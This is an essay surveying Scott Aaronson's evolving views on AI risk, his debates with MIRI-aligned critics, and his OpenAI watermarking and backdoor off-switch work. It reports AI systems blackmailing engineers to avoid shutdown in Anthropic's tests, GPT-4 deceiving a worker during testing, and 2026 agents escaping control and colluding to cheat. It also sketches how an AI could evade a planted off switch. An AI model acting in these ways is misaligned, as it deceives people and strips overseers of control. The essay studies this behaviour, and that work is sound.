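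In response to item 4, Kosoy also argued that proving theorems is another way to get feedback, as Aaronson's own rule implies. She said most of the uncertainty about AI concerns algorithms, which mathematicians can study directly. She compared studying AI safety without a general theory of intelligent agents to studying airplane safety without aerodynamics. Experimenters can make an existing model safer, but without a theory nobody knows how far the result generalizes. She also said Aaronson had misdescribed Yudkowsky, who had praised safety research at two organizations, Anthropic and Redwood. MIRI also had its own project to train language models, using role-playing adventures annotated with thoughts.

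Her point about generalization is now easier to test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers who planned to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this behavior in Anthropic's Claude models largely to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, which was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models could use tools and act on their own. So the lesson Aaronson drew from InstructGPT held for chatbots but did not fully apply to later systems.

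The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas much like those in the test. The rate of bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much material it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations far from its training.

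The researchers got better results with a less direct method, training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Although the AI in these conversations faces no temptation itself, the training matched the best earlier result with one twenty-eighth as much material, and the model did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of bad behavior rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

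This is good evidence for Aaronson's method. The researchers learned from a second set of tests that their first remedy was shallow, and they were surprised by what worked. The results are much weaker evidence that the method will keep working. Kutasov and colleagues showed that good behavior can carry over from one kind of situation to another in the same model, but the Orthodox doubt that it will carry over to a far more capable one. The tests also depended on the models not having read about the blackmail scenario, so the researchers used models whose initial training came before Anthropic published it. That precaution would not help against an AI that could work out for itself that it was in a test.

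### Persuading the public or consulting it

The blackmail experiment was also meant for policymakers. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have something to describe to them, with results "visceral enough to land with people." Aaronson would have approved, since he thought people needed to try AI for themselves before they could believe what it could do, let alone decide what to do about it.

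Aaronson's essay called winning broad public support for one's AI policy "something close to a deontological imperative," meaning a duty that holds even when breaking it would have better results. Kokotajlo asked whether people should still focus on outreach if choosing it over safety research would probably doom the world. Aaronson conceded that if experts could save the world only by doing something they couldn't justify to the public, then of course they should do it. But he said that before he believed he was in that situation, he would remind himself "about 500 times" that he was "running on corrupted hardware," Yudkowsky's phrase for people's tendency to deceive themselves.

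He opposed secrecy for more practical reasons. He told Filan that science had succeeded for 300 years because scientists shared their discoveries and tried to replicate them, while secrecy lets bad ideas fester. He also thought people would be angry if a closed group made decisions that affected everyone, and that societies without a democratic way to settle disagreements have usually settled them by violence. He thought an AI project might one day have to become secret, as the Manhattan Project did, but he wanted to put that off for as long as possible.

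Filan pointed out that if everybody could build a nuclear weapon, governing such weapons democratically would be very hard. Aaronson answered that he would want to see clearly how publishing would put someone in danger before he advised anyone to stop. He added that if OpenAI held back because of a general worry about speeding up AI, Google, Facebook or the Chinese government would go ahead anyway. He was stricter about releasing models. When a commenter called abe demanded that OpenAI release its code and models, Aaronson replied that anyone could then run them without the safeguards. He agreed with abe that a democratic process should help determine the values of powerful AI, but had no design for one.

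Kokotajlo asked whether Aaronson had sought public approval for his watermarking project, and whether OpenAI had sought it before releasing GPT-3. He argued that Reform advocates shouldn't claim public support until somebody had held a public debate and taken opinion polls.

When the essay appeared, MIRI was not doing much to win over the public. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky had announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" that April, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. Kosoy mentioned in the thread that MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default. In an update at the end of 2024, MIRI explained that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 because it had concluded that the whole field was moving far too slowly to prevent disaster. It began to turn to communications and governance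 in 2023, the year after the essay.

Under its 2024 strategy, MIRI aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It wants to reach policymakers and their advisers first, but also the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. It planned mostly introductory material, including a short popular book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls for an immediate halt to developing superintelligence.

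So the contrast in item 2, as Aaronson worded it, no longer exists. His half-joking ninth difference is even more out of date, because MIRI now devotes much of its effort to explaining the basics to newcomers.

One remaining difference is over whether to persuade the public or consult it. MIRI already knows what it wants governments to do. Its communications staff reject advice to be more diplomatic and say they want to "shatter" the range of politically acceptable opinion. Aaronson told Filan that AI developers should talk to many sectors of society and get their feedback. But in the essay itself he writes only of getting people "on board with one's preferred AI policy," which is also persuasion.

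Aaronson has even helped with MIRI's campaign. In his post about the book, he urged everyone who cares about the future to read it, and wrote that if governments won't become more cautious about AI on their own, citizens should press them to. He was still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. In February 2026, Aaronson (2026) announced that he would host Soares at the University of Texas for a talk and a public discussion of the book.

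Outreach can also backfire. In the comments on his 2025 post, Aaronson said one could argue that Yudkowsky had helped bring about what he warned against, because his warnings drew the attention of people like Elon Musk to the possibility of powerful AI and so played a part in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. The two camps may also undercut each other. The online essay *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* says that people who think alignment is nearly impossible have to argue for a shutdown, while those who think it is achievable have to argue for research, and that outsiders may use the quarrel as an excuse to ignore both. As a compromise, it suggests that people work hard on alignment and also slow AI down as much as they can.

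### One drastic step

The case for a pivotal act is that one laboratory can't protect the world just by being careful. In his lecture, Aaronson explained the worry that once powerful AI is everywhere, a single person who forgot to forbid their AI from doing something extremely dangerous could destroy everything. If so, the first group to have an aligned AI might need to use it to stop anyone from ever building a misaligned one. Aaronson's example was a worldwide surveillance regime.

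He did not explain how such an act might itself cause the calamity, but it is easy to imagine. The group would have to get a very powerful AI before anyone else did, be right that it was aligned, and then use it on countries that had not agreed and might fight back.

Kokotajlo said that the Orthodox had the same fear, but thought that without a pivotal act, someone would build a misaligned AI. He also found the surveillance example less outlandish than it sounded, because governments already look for secret nuclear and biological weapons programs and press countries to stop them. The original example, which was even gentler, was to use a narrow AI (one with limited abilities) to work out how to copy alignment researchers' minds into computers, where they could think faster and find a better solution.

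But he wanted to drop the term "pivotal act". He thought it encouraged people to make AI more powerful on the grounds that they would use it for good. Aaronson thought people knew so little about what a useful pivotal act would be that the term didn't help. Kokotajlo suggested saying instead that the world needs to coordinate to avoid building misaligned AI above a certain level of ability, and needs much more alignment research quickly.

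Dropping the term does not solve the problem of the careless builder, for which Aaronson had only a temporary answer. In the thread, he said he was relying on the enormous cost of training the best models to limit them to a few companies and governments for quite a while. Those few might adopt safeguards as standard practice. He hoped that by the time this stopped working, there would be better solutions, such as powerful good AI systems that could counteract the bad ones. This is fairly close to a pivotal act, and differs mainly in that the good systems would have to keep counteracting the bad ones, while a pivotal act is supposed to settle the matter once.

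MIRI now asks governments to prepare an "off-switch," meaning international controls on computing power that could halt any dangerous AI development. A halt would serve the same purpose as a pivotal act, but governments would agree to it openly. That answers part of Aaronson's objection, but it is still unclear whether a halt could work. He had told Filan that it would be very hard to get every developer to hold back because of an abstract danger. MIRI concedes that persuading governments will be difficult, but considers this the most viable path.

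### Inside or outside the scientific mainstream

Aaronson wanted safety research to strike other scientists, or at least other AI researchers, as correct, original and interesting. He thought this had finally become possible. His examples included interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) and work on inputs that people design to fool a network.

He had another reason besides good publicity. He compared science to the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record in which each new block of entries has to connect to the blocks before it. Anyone can add a block, and some blocks are important enough to change the direction of the chain or undo decades of earlier work. But nobody can start a separate chain and still claim the authority the main one has earned. He said, without naming any, that research communities that tried this usually had a sorry record.

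Kokotajlo replied that the Orthodox would love to have mainstream science on board but that it changes too slowly. He wasn't sure what Aaronson meant by saying that they repudiate its norms. He thought the charge was unfair if Aaronson meant that they had lower standards of evidence. If Aaronson meant that they gave their results directly to AI companies without first publishing in prestigious journals, Kokotajlo saw only a disagreement about strategy. Kokotajlo had been a graduate student and was disillusioned with academia, partly because of the replication crisis, in which many published findings didn't hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. He thought people could do good research outside academia and bring it in later.

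The blockchain comparison allows for this, since a block can come from anyone. The dispute is about how long research can safely wait before outsiders check it, which depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. The commenter 4gravitons gave a better argument for involving the mainstream early. A Manhattan Project works well for a specific task when scientists already have nearly all the theory they need. When they don't, the right idea could come from anywhere, so it is better to have everyone in computer science dabble in AI safety, as physicists did in quantum computing.

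The camps still disagree on this point. MIRI wants technically skilled audiences to hold it to a high standard, but it doesn't expect to convince a large majority of officially recognized AI experts and doesn't think it has to.

In the most hostile comment in the thread, a reader called Simon accused Aaronson of joining the field only once it had gained status. Simon blamed a "gigantic bias" against conclusions too far from respectable opinion, and argued that the same bias now kept Aaronson from accepting MIRI's view.

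Aaronson called this version of events "not entirely false." He replied that a field needs both people far outside the consensus and people who move the consensus toward them. Quantum computing needed David Deutsch, a "prophet" who helped lay down its mathematical basis in the 1980s, and Peter Shor, whose technical results convinced the world that quantum computers could be dramatically faster at problems people cared about. In his account, outsiders tend to laugh at the cautious careerists who arrive late, while the careerists feel as if they have landed a spacecraft on Mars and must give most of the credit to a science-fiction author.

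The comparison is a little generous to the Reform side, because alignment has had no result as decisive as Shor's. It also doesn't quite answer Simon, who was asking whether Aaronson could accept an unpopular conclusion in time to act on it. Waiting for consensus is sensible when people can correct their mistakes afterward, but the Orthodox believe they can't do that with superhuman AI.

Aaronson answered more directly in his 2025 post on the book, writing that it would have been better if he had reached his current position earlier, without needing reality to "bonk me over the head." But he agreed with a commenter called matt, who argued that a ten-year head start had achieved nothing significant because most useful alignment work requires an AI to work on. He also stood by his old question of what anyone was supposed to do about the danger in 2008.

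## How Aaronson applied his view: watermarked text and warning signs

In his November 2022 lecture, Aaronson said that at OpenAI he had looked for projects that met three criteria: OpenAI could deploy the result in GPT or another current system, it would address a real safety worry, and theoretical computer science could contribute to it. He had been afraid that no project would meet all three.

When OpenAI recruited Aaronson, its researchers were excited about IP = PSPACE, a famous theorem from 1990. It implies that a weak questioner can get reliable answers from an all-powerful but untrustworthy source by choosing the questions cleverly. For example, if White can always win at chess, an alien that had worked out the game completely could prove this to people who didn't trust it. OpenAI hoped that people could check a superhuman AI in a similar way. Aaronson told Filan that his early attempts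 never got beyond an analogy, because "White can always win" is a precise mathematical statement and "the AI loves humanity" is not. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him in their weekly calls for a mathematical definition of goodness, and Aaronson kept promising to think about it.

He got further when he asked how people would misuse GPT. Trolls on his blog had been impersonating people convincingly, and he realized that GPT would make this much easier. Nearly every misuse he could think of, from mass propaganda to cheating on term papers, depended on hiding that GPT had written the text, so a hidden watermark would make them all harder.

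### How the watermark works

OpenAI could instead have stored everything GPT wrote and searched the records, but someone might use the search results to learn what other people had been asking GPT. It could also have trained another AI to recognize GPT's writing. Such detectors already existed, but they made mistakes such as attributing parts of the Bible to a machine. They would also tend to become less accurate as language models got better at writing like people.

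A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Each time, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the system normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson replaced the random choice with a pseudorandom one, which looks random to anyone who doesn't have a secret key.

The key assigns each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, which also depends on the few tokens before it. If the model gives the token probability p, the system calculates r^(1/p) and picks the token with the largest result. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the key assigns them 0.6 and 0.9. The first word scores 0.6^1.25, or about 0.53. The second scores 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the system picks the less likely word, but only because its r is so close to 1.

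This rule leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. To someone without the key, each r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A token with probability p has a result below x when its r is below x^p, which happens with probability x^p, so the probability density of its result at x is p·x^(p−1). The token is chosen with that result if all the others are lower. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1−p, so the chance of this is x^(1−p). Multiplying the two gives p·x^(p−1)·x^(1−p), which equals p for every x. Integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives p as the token's total chance of being chosen.

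The watermark therefore doesn't make the writing worse. It does reduce variety, because the same prompt would always produce the same text. The system could avoid this by mixing in some true randomness, but that would weaken the signal.

To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It computes r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1−r)), which is large when r is close to 1. In ordinary text, each token adds 1 on average, so the expected total for 100 tokens is 100. If the 100 tokens are watermarked and each was chosen between two equally likely options, the system always picked the option with the larger r, which raises the average to 1.5 and the expected total to 150. The total for 100 tokens of ordinary text typically varies by about 10, and it would reach 150 by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 texts.

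Real text is harder to watermark because the model often has little choice of what comes next. After "The ball rolls down the," GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. A list of the first 200 prime numbers can hardly carry a watermark at all, because its contents are fixed. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows in proportion to (1/δ²)·log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how open the choice of token is, and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the text needed, while reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it.

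Aaronson also had to decide how many tokens each r should depend on. With only one, the system would keep favoring the same words and readers might notice, but with hundreds, changing one word would spoil a long stretch of the signal. He used five, including the candidate itself, so small edits leave most of the signal intact, although thorough rewriting can remove it.

Keeping the key secret also prevents someone from watermarking a vile text to make it look as if OpenAI's model wrote it. But then the public has to trust OpenAI to check for watermarks honestly. Aaronson wanted a scheme in which anyone could check for the watermark but only the developer could insert it, and he didn't know how to build one.

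The scheme clearly passes his three tests. Its mathematics is clean because it is a wrapper around GPT, so Aaronson could prove things about it without understanding how the model works inside. For the same reason, it doesn't help predict what a model will do or control one that has goals of its own. It addresses the misuse that the Reform camp worries about, but not the main Orthodox worry.

Another of his projects was more closely related to that worry. Four computer scientists had shown how to plant a "backdoor" in a simple neural network, so that one special input would produce bizarre output. Even someone who could see every number in the network would have to solve a problem that computer scientists believe is very hard to find the backdoor. Some people saw this as bad news for safety, but Aaronson suggested using such a backdoor as an off switch that an AI couldn't find and remove.

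Aaronson saw two ways an AI could get around the backdoor. It could train a replacement without the backdoor, but it would then face its own alignment problem, because it would have to make the replacement share its goals. It could also block any command to shut down, so the backdoor would have to trigger something the AI might do anyway. The proof covered only very shallow networks, and this project was much further from use than the watermark.

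### What became of the watermark

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype of the watermark, and a few hundred tokens were usually enough for a reasonable signal. After ChatGPT came out, newspapers began writing about the problem Aaronson had been working on since the summer. *South Park* featured a bearded wizard whose falcon cawed at text written by ChatGPT. "That's my job!" Aaronson told Filan. But OpenAI was still weighing whether to use the watermark.

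OpenAI had still not released its watermarking tool in August 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported that it had been ready for about a year. The Journal also reported that nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users in a survey had said the tool would put them off. OpenAI said it was also concerned that the watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Google DeepMind put a different text watermark into its Gemini models and described it in *Nature* that October.

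Aaronson had foreseen this difficulty. He told Filan that any safety measure is "only as good as the AI creator's willingness to deploy it." He had hoped that if watermarking was cheap and harmless, the few companies with the best models would all adopt it, much as search engines agreed to skip websites whose owners opt out. But a company that adopts it first risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't, which is a small example of the slow disaster he described in the essay. He also considered watermarking a temporary measure, since he expected people to be running models almost as good as the companies' best on their own computers by about 2027.

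### What would change his mind

Filan asked Aaronson what would make him more or less worried about AI. Aaronson said he was planning a blog post about "fire alarms," events people should decide in advance how to respond to. One of his examples was a suicide plausibly connected to conversations with a chatbot. A report of such a case emerged soon after they recorded the interview. But Aaronson had also said that when hundreds of millions of people use something, almost any such event will happen to someone. He noted that we accept tens of thousands of road deaths a year to have a transportation system. Such an alarm is of little use unless people have agreed on how many cases are too many.

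He said he would be more frightened the first time an AI deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself across the internet or covered its tracks. In the same interview, he praised a report on how testers had got GPT-4 to hire a human worker under false pretenses. He didn't treat that deception as a warning sign, presumably because the testers, rather than GPT-4, had set the goal.

The evidence from 2026 is harder to dismiss. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) described how AI agents had escaped their developers' control that summer and worked together to cheat on tasks. Aaronson had asked for a sign that would show everyone this was no longer science fiction, and by that standard it hardly matters if the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, in ways nobody wanted. That same month, he accepted that this kind of warning had come true.

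Aaronson would need something more measurable to join Yudkowsky's camp. He imagined a test on which smarter people and smarter AIs reliably score higher, and on which people could still recognize a superhuman score. People would agree beforehand which scores were dangerous. If larger models were on track to reach those scores soon, anyone in business, government or science could follow the argument for quickly halting AI development. A sudden jump in scores would give no such warning, and he doubted that the world would stop without a reason people could understand.

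Aaronson suggested open mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, as a possible test because people can recognize a solution even when they can't find one. He did not say that solving any particular problem should count as a warning sign. Computers had been superhuman at chess for a quarter of a century without becoming dangerous, and he thought only that mathematics might be "a little bit closer" to the kind of test he wanted. He also mentioned tests of hacking and deception.

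AI then got better at mathematics much faster than Aaronson expected. In 2022, he thought that in perhaps five years people like him would use AI as research assistants, at least to prove the minor steps in their papers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 major results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward for as long as he had known her. In early November, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that AI had also proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009.

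On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used the company's models to prove a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. The original 1859 hypothesis implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The night before the announcement, someone at a dinner had asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away, and he had answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. He recalled the exchange the next morning in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

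Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered this a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. P versus NP, the other famous problem he had named to Filan, was still open.

Strictly speaking, these proofs don't meet his condition, because nobody had agreed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would put an AI in the dangerous range. They show superhuman ability on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is different from the ability to plot against people. But they make it much harder to argue that AI will stay near the human level. They also expose a weakness in the plan, since a warning sign works only if people agree on it beforehand. GPT was still struggling with competition problems when Aaronson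 described the test, and fewer than four years later AI was solving the hardest problems on his list.

Aaronson also told Filan that he would worry less if AI became more powerful and more common but plainly remained a set of tools, no more likely to plot against anyone than Microsoft Excel. He knew that this would not reassure Yudkowsky, because an AI could be pretending to be a tool, but Aaronson wanted evidence of such pretense before he would worry about it. Companies have since built AI that acts on its own, as he expected, and the agents of 2026 are not plainly tools in his sense.

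### His views since 2023

In his February 2023 post *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson introduced his best-known number, the "Faust parameter," named after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. It is the highest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he said it might be as high as 2%. Many readers mistook this for his estimate of the chance that AI would destroy humanity, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why he put the risk so low.

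In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published that March, Aaronson pointed out that he had never said this. But he then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2% as well. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central part in saving humanity. This 2% was a forecast, whereas the earlier 2% was a risk he would accept. The forecast leaves out catastrophes in which AI plays only a minor part, so it is consistent with his higher odds of extinction from all causes. He concluded that AI research should go ahead "with extreme caution." The first commenter reasonably asked what would count as extreme caution.

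The Faust parameter also fits poorly with Aaronson's views on democracy. Faust gambled only with his own soul, whereas everyone would share this risk, including people who don't care about the answers. Aaronson was describing his own preference, though, not proposing a policy.

Most of the March post concerned his feelings. He wrote that the doomers were asking him to fear an alien because it was so much smarter than he was, even if it had never harmed anyone. The request reminded him of his school bullies and of people who persecute intellectuals, and he said that opposing such people had been the "North Star" of his life. He admitted that this was an emotional answer to an emotional question.

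Aaronson also disputed the "orthogonality thesis," on which the Orthodox case relies. It holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a mind far beyond Einstein's could care only about paper clips. Aaronson accepted that such a mind was possible but thought it would take some effort to produce. He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and that the more moral side won the Second World War partly because it attracted the better scientists. He proposed a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead, in which intelligence and goals can vary independently, but only to a degree.

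World War II is weak evidence that learning makes people kinder, since the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. Even if it does, people start with human feelings that learning can build on. A commenter, JimV, noted that evolution gave people their drives, whereas engineers will give AI its own. Aaronson's better point was that ChatGPT did not seem to pursue any single goal, so future AIs might not either.

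Later that month, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training larger models. Aaronson replied in a blog post that any shutdown should at least have a coherent reason. He asked the signatories whether they would also have paused the printing press, why they had chosen six months, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He also asked whether they had been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until the week before.

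Aaronson thought the Orthodox could answer all four questions. They believed AI differs from the printing press because it could become to us what we are to orangutans. They considered a six-month pause far too short but better than nothing, and wanted work to resume only when people could explain mathematically why an AI won't do harm. They had never called GPT-4 unimpressive, and its abilities were the reason they were terrified. Aaronson found this position consistent, but he still could not see why GPT-5 was so much more likely to lead to everyone's death than to the world being saved.

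Aaronson wrote that a single "major human tragedy" caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. A commenter, Alexis Hunt, replied that he paid too much attention to tragedies and not enough to statistics, because AI was likely to do most of its harm in ways that nobody could trace to it case by case. If she is right, AI might do its worst damage without causing the kind of tragedy that would make him support a pause.

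Aaronson's leave at OpenAI, planned for one year, lasted until 2024. By 2025 he was recommending Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and by September 2026 he had gone further. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that twenty years earlier, skeptics like him said they would panic once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the great problems of mathematics. He thought that both had now happened and that an honest skeptic had to panic. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes, and that "you and I were *wrong* about it."

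Aaronson also agreed with critics that belief in AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic faith. But he said that believing in it now was like accepting Jesus after his return to earth, because people could read the news instead of having to trust anyone's predictions.

This is a large change from the first item on his 2022 list, which made AI one of several grave dangers. He now ranked it above the rest. But he did not say that Yudkowsky was right about how it would end. He still wrote of succeeding or failing to direct AI toward human flourishing, which would make no sense if failure were certain. His position on speed is harder to place. He dated the "first rumblings" to AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best players of the board game Go a decade earlier. Ten years is too slow to count as FOOM by his own definition, but most of what alarmed him had happened in a few months.

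In September, he called his own position "merely the conservative, skeptical position of 2006," updated for late 2026, rather than Reform or Orthodox. In the 2022 lecture, he had wondered whether he was just 20 years behind Yudkowsky and would eventually become a doomer too. He was still working on the problem, and by early October he had announced a new course at the University of Texas on the theory of AI alignment. That November, when Moshkovitz told him about a water leak at home, he answered that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months, and she said they should still fix the leak.
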